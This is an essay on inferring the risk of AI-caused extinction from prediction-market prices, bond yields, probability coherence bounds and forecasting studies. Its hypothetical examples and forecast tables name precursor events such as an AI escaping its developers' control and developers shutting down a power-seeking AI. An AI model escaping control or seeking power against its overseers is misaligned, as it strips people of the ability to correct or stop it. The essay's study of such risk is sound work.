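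Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for the cause of the losses on long shots and mostly ruled out explanations. The losses were not confined to a few gamblers with a taste for long shots. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past preference for them lost 22.0% on such purchases in the following month, and everyone else lost 20.3%. Experience didn't eliminate the losses either. Long shots lost more on contracts where Polymarket's rules let sellers put up less cash, at 26% per dollar compared with 10% elsewhere. This is some evidence against blaming the bias on tied-up money, but the comparison is between different events, so it doesn't show what the rules caused.

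Disagreement alone can also produce the bias, without anyone misjudging anything. In the example with sceptics and worried traders, the price was 20 cents while the average belief was 10.8%. Manski notes that in 1977 the economist Mukhtar Ali proposed this explanation for the bias in horse-race betting.

The main limitation for AI precursors is that the data cover only short horizons. No contract in the data was bought more than about three and a half years before its result, and the returns exclude contracts that had not settled by March 2026. Long-dated disaster contracts could be much more overpriced than these figures suggest, because the cost of waiting would add to whatever causes the bias in short-dated ones.

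### Survival until settlement

The collection problem affects precursors too, since a trader gains nothing from a payment that arrives after her death. Write S for the event that she survives until settlement and can use the money. If she buys Yes at price p, she gains 1 − p when A happens and she survives, and loses p when A doesn't happen and she survives. She breaks even when

P(A and S)(1 − p) = P(not A and S)p,

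which gives

p = P(A and S) / P(S).

Suppose A has a probability of 10%, half of the worlds with A end before payment, and everyone survives in all other worlds. Then P(A and S) is 5% and P(S) is 95%, so the price is about 5.3%. If nine-tenths of the worlds with A end before payment, the price falls to 1.1%.

The price therefore understates a precursor most when extinction is likely to follow it quickly. We could undo the distortion if we knew what share of worlds with A survive until settlement. Calling that share s, and still assuming survival without A, the true probability is

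P(A) = p / [p + s(1 − p)].

But s is one minus the chance of dying between A and the payment, and that chance is close to P(E|A), which the market was meant to help us find. A trader who thinks s is 0.9 would read a price of 5.3 cents as a 5.8% probability of A, while one who thinks s is 0.5 would read the same price as 10%.

The same result appears in *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), which uses a standard model of financial assets. The model allows for a date after which money no longer affects anyone's welfare, because AI has either killed everyone ("doom") or made everything abundant ("bliss"). The price of a risky payment relative to a certain one then depends only on worlds where that date has not arrived. The price of a Yes contract is such a relative price, because a Yes and a No contract together always pay $1. The formula therefore applies to hopeful precursors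 too, so a contract on explosive economic growth would be too cheap if winners expected to have no use for the money.

Settling early helps because, if the exchange pays as soon as A happens, a Yes holder only needs to live long enough to spend the winnings. This nearly removes the problem for a capability milestone that comes years before any catastrophe, but it does little for a disaster that kills everyone within days. No holders must still wait until the deadline. If 5% of the worlds without A end before then, a precursor with a true probability of 10% would trade at about 10.5%.

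Resale only partly corrects the low price, because the next buyer also has to survive to collect. In the earlier example, the precursor A has a 10% probability, and half of the worlds with A end before payment. Suppose A happens only after an early warning, which has a 20% chance of arriving and raises A's probability to 50%. Once the warning arrives, the contract is worth 0.25 / 0.75, or 33 cents, to a buyer who plans to hold it until settlement. A trader today who plans to sell at that moment and spend the proceeds will pay 20% of 33 cents, or 6.7 cents. That is more than the 5.3 cents she would pay if she had to hold the contract until settlement, but well below 10 cents. Yudkowsky's Manifold market, which relies entirely on resale, has the same weakness.

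### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Surviving traders may also value a dollar differently depending on what happened. Let m be the value of an extra dollar at settlement, with one average for worlds where A happened and another for worlds where it didn't. The price becomes

p = P(A)m(A) / [P(A)m(A) + P(not A)m(not A)].

The survival formula is the special case in which m is zero for the dead and the same for everyone else. If A is a disaster that leaves people poorer, a dollar afterwards may be worth twice as much to them as it would have been without A. A precursor with a probability of 10% would then trade at 18%. People would buy Yes at that price for the same reason they buy fire insurance, which also loses money on average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz excluded this motive by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets. That assumption is reasonable for a football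 match, but not for an AI disaster or the automation of most jobs.

The effect could go the other way. A disaster severe enough to close banks might leave the winner with a balance she can't spend. Abundance also makes money less valuable. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines aligned transformative AI as technology that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output nearly fourteenfold. If a trader with log utility saw her income grow by the same factor, an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to her. Assuming her income would otherwise stay flat, a $1 contract on a milestone that leads to such growth and has a 10% chance of happening would trade at about 0.8 cents.

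A contract on a milestone that arrives just before the boom might instead be priced above the milestone's probability. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI shifts income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and people's share of that control depends on how rich they are when the technology arrives. Money is most valuable just beforehand, because it buys a larger share of the income that follows, so a contract that pays out then is worth more to traders. Competition for wealth pushes one-year interest rates in the model to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it.

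### The argument from interest rates

Because of these differences in the value of money, bond prices may also reflect what investors expect. A bond pays later, so it is less attractive to people who expect to be dead or very rich by then. Unlike a contract on extinction, the bond market lets a pessimist benefit while she is alive, because she can sell her bonds, or borrow, and spend the money now. If enough people did this, bond prices would fall and interest rates would rise.

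Chow and colleagues argue from this that either kind of transformative AI, if investors expected it soon, would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a simple model with steady growth,

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and γ is again aversion to risk. To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with later economic growth, and used inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates more widely. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth could raise them while fear of extinction lowered them.

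In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong about it.

Low interest rates are stronger evidence against some beliefs than others. With γ = 1, investors who were certain of 30% growth would require rates about 30 percentage points higher, and rates haven't risen nearly that much. But a 10% chance of extinction spread over thirty years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the annual rate given by the formula. A 10% chance of abundance adds no more than that, because at most it makes money useless in a tenth of possible worlds. An increase this small would be very hard to detect among everything else that moves interest rates, so low bond yields are only weak evidence against a 10% credence in extinction.

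Studying how interest rates change around AI news avoids having to explain their overall level. Andrews and Farboodi found that US Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In their model, this means that each release reduced investors' yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.13 points, reduced the growth they expected, or did some of both. A lower probability of doom or bliss seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in yields. Over the fifteen releases in their average, that probability would have fallen by about 2 points in total, so it must have started at about 2% a year or higher, unless something raised it again between releases.

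A later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 releases up to December 2025. Yields again fell, mostly around releases that were good news about AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast. This is hard to reconcile with the simple theory, in which faster progress should raise yields by bringing either doom or bliss closer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron call the fall in yields a puzzle and doubt that falling growth expectations fully explain it.

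Theory may not settle which way rates should move. Blockworks reports on a second model by Maresca, in which workers can't invest in risky assets and save heavily because AI threatens their wages. Their savings push the risk-free rate down to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI mainly gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar later is worth less. If it leads to new treatments for ageing, people might save more to afford them.

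Yields also respond to forces unrelated to extinction or abundance. A 2026 Reuters column suggested that long-term bond markets might be adjusting to heavy spending on AI, with oil-driven inflation also pushing yields up. Companies that borrow to build data centres can raise interest rates even if no one expects extinction. Federal Reserve policymakers disagree about these forces too. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite one governor's argument that tariffs and other fiscal policies were strongly lowering the natural rate of interest.

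Even if economists could isolate the effect of AI, they would still have to distinguish investors' fear of extinction from their hope for abundance. Andrews and Farboodi's model represents both outcomes as a date after which money stops mattering, so an investor who became sure that AI would kill everyone in 2040 would pay the same price for a bond as one who became sure that it would end scarcity that year.

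## What do coherent precursor prices imply about extinction?

Suppose none of those distortions existed, so that a contract trading at 30 cents meant a probability of exactly 30%. A wide range of credences in extinction would usually still be consistent with the market's probabilities, and anyone who accepted those probabilities would have to use their own judgement to choose among them.

### De Finetti's theorem

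In the nineteenth century, George Boole posed the general problem of finding the probability of one event from the probabilities of others connected with it. Bruno de Finetti solved it in the 1930s and later called his solution the fundamental theorem of probability. *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) proves the theorem using little more than high-school mathematics.

De Finetti defined coherence through betting. In his setup, a bookmaker posts a probability for each of several events and must accept bets on either side at those odds. Her probabilities are coherent if no customer can pick a set of bets that makes money however the events turn out. De Finetti showed that the usual rules of probability follow from this requirement.

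The theorem is about adding one more event to a coherent list. The probabilities that the bookmaker can give the new event without becoming incoherent form an interval that includes its endpoints. If the original list is incoherent, no probability for the new event can make it coherent. For example, Manifold's prices are 56% for an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people and 55% for one that kills at least 1,000. These prices are incoherent because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so no credence in extinction is consistent with both.

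Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, turned the theorem into a calculation by linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values of a quantity when the unknowns behind it must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of possible worlds, one for each combination of outcomes that logic allows. Capotorti, Lad and Sanfilippo (2017), in *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions*, give an example with two events that have probabilities of 70% and 20%. The probability that both happen or neither does can be anything from 10% to 50%.

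We can set up a similar program for extinction. Let A₁ be the event that a company builds an AI system able to do almost any job by 2040, and let A₂ be the event that an AI system escapes its developers' control for at least a month by then. Suppose their contracts trade at 90 cents and 30 cents (these prices are invented). Assume also that AI can't cause extinction by 2040 unless both events happen. That leaves five possible worlds:

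| A₁ happens | A₂ happens | Extinction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | q₁ |
| Yes | No | No | q₂ |
| No | Yes | No | q₃ |
| Yes | Yes | No | q₄ |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | q₅ |

None of the five probabilities can be negative, and they must satisfy

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 1

q₂ + q₄ + q₅ = 0.9

q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 0.3.

The probability of extinction, P(E), is q₅. The last equation limits it to at most 0.3, which it reaches when q₁ = 0.1, q₂ = 0.6 and the other two are zero. It is zero if q₄ is 0.3 instead. The coherent values of P(E) therefore run from 0 to 30%. As *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) points out, de Finetti gave no specific rule for choosing a value inside the interval, so the midpoint of 15% is no better supported than 1% or 29%.

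The 30% limit comes entirely from the assumption that extinction requires both events. If we dropped that assumption, we would have to add three more worlds, in which extinction happens without A₁, without A₂, or without either. The interval would then run from 0 to 100%, as it would for two contracts unrelated to extinction. A precursor can be strong evidence about extinction, but its price gives no bound unless we add a logical connection or a conditional probability.

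### Events that extinction requires

The simplest useful connection is that extinction entails some other event C. If AI kills everyone by 2100, for example, then AI has killed at least a million people by 2100. The worlds with C consist of the worlds with extinction and the worlds with C but no extinction, so

P(C) = P(E) + P(C and not E),

and P(E) can't be greater than P(C).

The Metaculus forecast of a 33% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100 gives a bound of this kind. If the population lost less than 10% in every five-year period, more than a fifth of humanity would still be alive after 75 years, so extinction by 2100 requires at least one five-year fall of 10% or more. Anyone who accepts the forecast must therefore put the probability of extinction by 2100 at no more than 33%, whether from AI alone or from all causes combined.

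C can be broader than extinction in its causes or its period, but it can't be narrower in either. The price of a market that closes in 2029 doesn't give an upper bound on the chance of extinction by 2100. Scrooge McDuck's series of markets excludes harm by an AI that follows an authorised human's orders, so its prices would not give an upper bound on the chance that obedient AI weapons kill everyone in a war. The safest way to get a bound is to copy the cause and the deadline from the definition of extinction and lower only the number of deaths.

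If extinction requires several events, its probability is at most the probability that they all happen. The prices of the separate events only partly determine that. In the program above, A₁ fails to happen in 10% of cases, so at most 10 of the 30 percentage points for A₂ can fall in worlds without A₁. The probability of both is therefore between 20% and 30%. The general rule for two events is one of the Fréchet inequalities, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

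max(0, P(A₁) + P(A₂) − 1) ≤ P(A₁ and A₂) ≤ min(P(A₁), P(A₂)).

A third contract, on A₁ and A₂ both happening, would settle where in this range the probability lies. If it traded at 20 cents, the upper limit on extinction would fall from 30% to 20%. A conditional market would also give the probability of both. If a contract on A₂ that refunds everyone unless A₁ happens traded at 25 cents, that probability would be 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%.

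Without such a contract, adding conditions may not lower the limit at all. Suppose extinction requires five events, each with a probability of 80%. If the same worlds tend to produce all five, the probability that they all happen could be as high as 80%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives a limit of 33%, but this assumes the events are independent. Separate markets on the five events would have the same prices in both cases.

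### Adding a conditional probability

Suppose a precursor A has a probability of 20%, and someone judges that extinction would have a 10% chance if A happened. The identity that splits extinction into worlds with A and worlds without it gives

P(E) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × P(E|not A).

P(E|not A) could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(E) could be anything from 2% to 82%. *Probability propagation rules for Aristotelian syllogisms* (2020) explains that de Finetti's theorem extends to conditional probabilities. Linear programming gives the same interval.

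The width of the interval is P(not A), here 80 percentage points, so a likely precursor bounds P(E) much more tightly than an unlikely one. If A had a probability of 95% and P(E|A) were still 10%, the interval would run from 9.5% to 14.5%. The best precursor is one that extinction requires, because P(E|not A) is then zero. If the original precursor met that condition, it would give exactly 2%, even though its probability is only 20%.

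A weaker assumption can still help with the many precursors that are neither likely nor strictly necessary. Someone might not know P(E|not A) but feel sure that it is no higher than P(E|A), because A is bad news. P(E|not A) is then at most 10%, and the interval for P(E) shrinks to between 2% and 10%. Lad and colleagues extended the theorem to accept such bounds and orderings as well as exact probabilities. The assumption is not always safe, though. An AI disaster that kills a few thousand people might frighten governments into strict regulation and so make extinction less likely than if the disaster had never happened.

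These narrower intervals all depend on P(E|A), which no market can provide, so two people who accept the same price can still get intervals that don't overlap.

### Why the lower bound stays at zero

Market prices can limit how high a coherent credence in extinction goes, but they can't force it above zero. This holds for any coherent set of prices on events that people could be alive to settle. Each combination of outcomes that has some probability under those prices could occur in a world where humanity survives, since otherwise nobody could settle the contracts. We can therefore assign all of each combination's probability to worlds where humanity survives, which leaves every price the same and makes the probability of extinction zero.

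The argument holds however grim the events are. It would be strange but coherent to believe that AI has a 99% chance of killing half of humanity by 2050 and a zero chance of killing everyone. *The fundamental theorems of prevision and asset pricing* also notes that de Finetti's test rules out only a guaranteed loss. The test permits someone to call a gamble fair when the best she can do is break even. A person who gives extinction a probability of zero would therefore pass, even though she would sell insurance against it for nothing, a deal on which she could lose but never gain.

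Some events come close to being exceptions. If an AI-designed virus made every human infertile, a contract on that event could pay out decades before the last person died. Its price alone would not put a floor under the probability of extinction, because scientists might find a cure. To get a floor, someone would have to add a judgement about P(E|A), as before.

Some definitions count a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, which leaves a small gap in the argument. Under these definitions, a few thousand people could survive an extinction and in principle settle a contract on it. The price of a contract on there being between 1 and 4,999 survivors would therefore be a lower bound on the probability of extinction in this wider sense. However, the contract would not cover outcomes in which everyone dies, and there would probably be no one to run the exchange.

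### When the upper bound fails

The upper bound is more useful, but it needs the true probability of C, and the price of a contract on C may be lower than that. Suppose a trader puts extinction at 5% and C, some large disaster that extinction would entail, at 7%. She values only payments that she will be alive to spend, and for simplicity assume that she survives unless everyone dies. As the survival formula in the previous section implies, she will value the contract at

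P(C and not E) / P(not E) = 0.02 / 0.95 ≈ 2.1%.

If every trader agreed with her, the contract would trade at about 2 cents. An outsider who used the price as an upper bound would conclude that the traders put extinction at 2.1% or less, when all of them put it at 5%.

Writing e for P(E) and c for P(C), the price is (c − e) / (1 − e). This is lower than e whenever

c < 2e − e².

For small probabilities, the bound fails if C is less than about twice as likely as extinction, that is, if extinction accounts for more than about half of C's probability.

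This condition is plausible for the largest AI disasters. In March 2025, Manifold's market on AI killing more than 5% of humanity before 2030 stood at 5%. The table shows what that price would mean if the market's traders cared only about worlds where they survive.

| Chance of extinction, given a disaster that large | Probability of the disaster | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
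| 50% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 34% | 31% |
| 99% | 84% | 83% |

The comment on that market, that AI would kill everyone in most worlds where it kills that many people, corresponds to the lower half of the table. As far as this distortion is concerned, people can treat 5% as an upper limit on extinction only if they think most such disasters would leave survivors. The price can't settle whether the comment is right, because how to interpret the price depends on the answer.

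Choosing a smaller disaster would reduce the distortion, since a smaller share of its probability would come from extinction. But smaller disasters are also more likely, so the bound is looser. Manifold's 56% for at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 is probably not much affected by traders' fear of dying, but it rules out only credences in extinction above 56%. The events that would give the tightest bounds are almost as unlikely as extinction, and their prices understate their probabilities the most.

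The same distortion makes some other events look too likely. *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a LessWrong post, suggests that either traders can make money by betting on "anti-extinction events" or prices are already biased towards them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a war halts AI development, which would rule out extinction, and a 20% chance of extinction otherwise. The overall chance of extinction is then 18%. A trader who values only the worlds she survives will pay 0.10 / 0.82, or 12.2 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if the war happens.

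Actual prices have violated the upper bound too. In early 2025, the price in Yudkowsky's Manifold market implied a 13% chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030. Another market implied only a 5% chance of AI killing more than 5% of humanity in the same period, although the first outcome would include the second. The survival formula might explain why the 5% was so low, but that market had seven traders, so it could equally have been chance. The 13% may also have been too high. Scrooge McDuck thinks that Manifold's extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls".

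Opinion polls are better suited to this purpose. Someone who answers a survey for a flat fee has no reason to leave out the worlds in which she dies, so she can report 7% for C and 5% for extinction. The same is true of reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters receive their reward soon after they answer. On Metaculus, the forecast depends on the forecaster's motives. If she simply reports what she believes, her forecast of C is an upper bound on her credence in extinction. If she wants the best possible score and doesn't care about her score after death, she will enter 2.1%, because she is in effect forecasting only the worlds in which she will see the result.

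If the same people answer both questions and each of them is coherent, the group's median for extinction can't exceed its median for C. This isn't guaranteed when different groups answer the two questions, and forecasts on Metaculus are not always coherent with one another.

### Does arbitrage keep prices coherent?

In theory, incoherent prices should not last long, because by de Finetti's definition they let someone profit without risk, which traders call arbitrage. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of two contracts on the 2028 presidential election, one on a Republican winning and one on J. D. Vance winning. Vance is a Republican, so the Republican contract should never be cheaper than the Vance contract.

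Suppose Yes on a Republican win costs 40 cents while Yes on a Vance win costs 43 cents. A trader can buy Yes on the Republican and No on Vance, which costs 57 cents, for a total of 97 cents. One of the two contracts pays $1 if Vance or a Democrat wins, and both pay if another Republican wins, so the trader receives at least $1. (Gebele and Matthes describe the payoff as a fixed $1, which omits the last case.) As people repeat the trade, the Republican contract should stop being cheaper than the Vance contract. The same trade works for any pair of events in which one entails the other, such as at least 10,000 deaths and at least 1,000 deaths.

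To see whether this happens in practice, Gebele and Matthes collected about 102,000 events from ten platforms and used a language model to find contracts on the same or logically related events. About 6% of the events had a counterpart on another platform. Even for the most heavily traded of these, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from where arbitrage should have put them, after allowing for trading costs. A simulated trader who always bought the most profitable pair of equivalent contracts and held it until settlement made more than 1,200% in 800 days, though a real trader might not have done as well.

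Gebele and Matthes's most striking case is the 2024 presidential election, since it attracted more than $4 billion of trading on Polymarket and Kalshi combined. Before election night, the two platforms' prices for a Trump victory differed by about 3 cents on average and by as much as 7 cents for sustained periods. Some of the gap may be due to wording, because Polymarket's contract depended on media organisations calling the race and Kalshi's depended on the inauguration. Gebele and Matthes treat Trump being inaugurated as entailing that the media had called the race for him. They concede in a footnote that the media could call the race for the loser, so a trader who relied on the entailment was taking a small risk.

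A gap of 3 cents matters much more for estimating extinction risk than for identifying the favourite in an election, because many forecasts of extinction are themselves below 5%. The study also excludes Manifold and Metaculus, where most of the extinction questions are, on the grounds that nobody there risks real money. Prices on those sites may well be less coherent, since arbitrage earns only mana on Manifold and is impossible on Metaculus.

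One way to allow for such errors is to enter each price in the linear program as a range. If the prices of the two precursors in the earlier example could each be 3 points too high or too low, the upper limit on extinction would rise from 30% to 33%. The range for the probability that both precursors happen would widen from 20–30% to 14–33%.

Arbitrage seems to work better inside a single platform, but mainly for simple relationships. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. Nearly all of it came from prices within one market that should have added up to $1. Only about $95,000 came from separate markets with a logical connection, such as one on who wins an election and another on the winning margin. That figure is small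 partly because such connections are hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to check more than 46,000 pairs of markets about the 2024 American elections, and only 13 passed a final manual check.

Another reason is that the trader usually has to wait for her money. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, studied this using an unusual feature of Polymarket. In a race with three candidates, No on two of them always pays the same as $1 plus Yes on the third. Polymarket lets traders exchange the first package for the second at any time, but not the reverse. Traders made an estimated $1.086 million from strategies that used the exchange, and only $32,000 by buying complete sets of contracts and holding them until settlement. Mispricing was also much rarer when traders could use the exchange to profit from it.

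These totals are far below those of Saguillo and colleagues, partly because Gebele and colleagues counted an exchange only if the trader had bought the contracts within about ten seconds beforehand. The comparison between the two directions is not an experiment, so other differences could have contributed, but the result fits the idea that arbitrage depends on getting the money back quickly. Polymarket's exchange applies to mutually exclusive outcomes, whereas death tolls are nested, so a trader who spotted an error in their relative prices would have to wait for settlement.

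*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) attributes much of the apparent inaccuracy of long-dated prices to this wait. *The Extent of Price Misalignment* lists further obstacles on older exchanges, such as movements in the exchange rate between the currencies used by Intrade and Betfair, and the fear that one of the two might close before paying out. That fear would be more serious for a contract that runs until 2100.

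Manifold's death-toll markets show how little arbitrage can do to correct prices over several years. In early 2025, a trader could have bought Yes on 1,000 deaths at 55% and No on 10,000 deaths at 44%. She would have paid 99 mana for a guaranteed 100 in 2029, a return of about 0.25% a year. Had the markets used dollars, and had she been able to earn 4% a year elsewhere, the guaranteed payment would have justified the trade only if the pair cost less than about 85 cents per guaranteed dollar. The 10,000-death price could have exceeded the 1,000-death price by more than 14 percentage points before she had a reason to correct them.

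Even perfect arbitrage would not make the upper bound valid. The traders described earlier, who put extinction at 5% and C at 7% and value only the worlds in which they survive, will price extinction at zero and C at 2.1 cents. Buying Yes on C and No on extinction then costs about $1.02. The pair pays $1 if neither happens and $2 if C happens without extinction. That is worth about $1.02 on average in the worlds these traders care about, so they expect no profit from the trade. The prices are coherent because they are the traders' probabilities on the assumption that humanity survives, and on that assumption the probability of extinction is zero.

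## How much should a precursor move the estimate of extinction?

Market prices can't force a credence in extinction above zero, so anyone who wants to learn from a precursor has to supply some conditional probabilities of her own. With these, she can calculate in advance how much she should expect to learn from whether the precursor happens. Researchers have used this calculation to look for the most informative questions about AI risk, but even the best found so far would change most people's estimates only a little.

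### Value of information

Suppose someone puts extinction at 2% and a precursor A at 10%, and would raise her estimate of extinction to 10% if A happened. Her estimate if A doesn't happen must then be

P(E|not A) = (0.02 − 0.10 × 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 1.1%.

Her estimate rises by 8 percentage points if A happens and falls by about 0.9 points if it doesn't. The rise has a 10% chance and the fall a 90% chance, so each is worth 0.8 points when weighted by its probability, and they cancel out. The expected changes cancel like this for any coherent set of beliefs. If she expected her estimate to be higher on average after learning whether A happens, she ought to raise it now.

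If a precursor would raise the estimate of extinction, its failure to occur should therefore lower the estimate slightly. When the precursor has a deadline, the estimate should fall gradually as years pass without it. Someone who raises her estimate after every incident but never lowers it after a year without one will become more and more worried, regardless of how dangerous AI is.

Since the expected change is always zero, it can't tell us which precursors are worth watching. Researchers instead ask how much uncertainty a precursor would remove, and measure uncertainty by entropy:

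H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%. In the example, she starts with H(2%) = 0.141 bits. If A happens, she will have H(10%) = 0.469 bits, and if it doesn't, H(1.1%) = 0.088 bits. The average is

0.10 × 0.469 + 0.90 × 0.088 ≈ 0.126 bits.

She therefore expects her uncertainty to fall by 0.015 bits, or about 11%. This expected reduction is the value of information.

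Her uncertainty actually goes up if A happens, because 10% is further from certainty than 2%. It may seem odd to give the alarming outcome no credit for informing her. Another formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the size of the change from an old belief p to a new belief p′:

D = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)].

This is never negative. It is 0.122 bits if A happens and 0.003 bits if it doesn't, and the average is again 0.015 bits. Counted this way, about four-fifths of the value comes from the possibility that A happens.

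The table compares this precursor with three others, for someone who starts at 2%.

| Chance of A | Extinction if A happens | Extinction if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 49% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.95% | 1.3% |

Extinction cannot happen without the precursor in the second row, and learning whether that precursor occurs removes almost half of the uncertainty. The event in the last row, like the nuclear attack on Tokyo in Karger and colleagues' example, is terrifying but so unlikely that learning whether it occurs removes little uncertainty on average.

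### The conditional trees study

In the study behind the conditional pairs on Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find precursors with a high value of information. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions.

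Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question and also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but with so few questions the difference could have been chance (p = 0.10).

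The nine-fold advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the shortlisted questions had already done well in the quick round, while the questions they were compared with were the most popular in another set. People who write questions for forecasting sites are also not usually trying to predict extinction. One of the popular questions, for example, was about a chess match involving a language model and scored 0.00%.

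The researchers also surveyed eleven experts who worried about AI, each of whom answered only a few of the questions. These experts put the probability of extinction at 17% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. Each score below is the average share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that knowing the answer to a question would remove.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
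|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | – |
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an AI system for seeking power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| High AI investment with poor safety indicators, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
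| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (popular question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters learned most from actual harm, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had built an "aligned" advanced AI system, roughly one that does what people want. The experts also found one of the popular questions more informative than most of the questions from the interviews. Questions that settle by 2030 removed 0.6% of the experts' uncertainty on average and later ones removed 5.9%, so the experts, who were the most worried about extinction, expected to learn little from the next few years.

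These averages depend on very few people, and sometimes on one. One superforecaster put the chance of administrative disempowerment (AI systems locking many people out of their savings, elections or jobs) at 0.5%, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's probability of extinction therefore came from cases where disempowerment happened, and the question scored 25% on their answers. It averaged about 0.5% on the answers of the other seven superforecasters. The top question, on a million deaths, also got its score from one person's strong opinion.

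Scores for the questions that settle by 2030 were also unstable, with almost no correlation (0.03) between the quick round and the careful round. In the quick round, every superforecaster who answered the revenue question gave it a value of zero, but in the careful round it ranked second among the 2030 questions. Scores for the later questions were much more consistent. None of the differences between individual questions' average scores was statistically significant, so the ranking in the table is only a rough guide.

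Treating the group averages as one person's beliefs is also risky. On average, the superforecasters put administrative disempowerment at 16% and said that it would multiply their estimate of extinction by 13. Nobody could coherently hold both views, because together they imply that extinction with disempowerment is about twice as likely as extinction overall.

In a 2024 follow-up, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of outcomes on four high-scoring questions. Three were the questions on a million deaths, administrative disempowerment and power-seeking, and the fourth was on whether experts think extinction-level pathogens will become feasible. If none of the four bad outcomes occurred, the group's estimate of extinction would fall from 0.94% to about 0.3%. If all four occurred, it would rise nearly elevenfold, to about 10%, which is still lower than the estimate the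 experts already held.

### Why precursors barely narrow the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute studied this gap in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read, argued and searched for questions whose answers would change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100, most of them due to settle by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

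The groups barely converged. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason. Participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

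This figure is so low partly because expected updates cancel. Suppose a concerned person puts A at 60%, and would put catastrophe at 28% if A happened and 8% if it didn't. A sceptic puts A at 20%, and would put catastrophe at 0.4% if A happened and 0.05% if it didn't. Their current estimates of catastrophe are 20% and 0.12%, a gap of 19.9 points. If they agreed about the chance of A, they would expect the gap to stay the same on average after learning whether A happened. It can shrink on average only because they disagree about A. If the real chance of A is 40%, the concerned person will end up at 16% on average and the sceptic at 0.19%, which reduces the expected gap to 15.8 points.

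A precursor therefore does little to settle the argument if both sides expect much the same thing in the near term, which seems to have been roughly the case here. Participants found that many of the usual topics, such as the economic effects of AI over the next few years, were weak tests of their disagreement. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics would therefore learn little about that change from an uneventful 2030.

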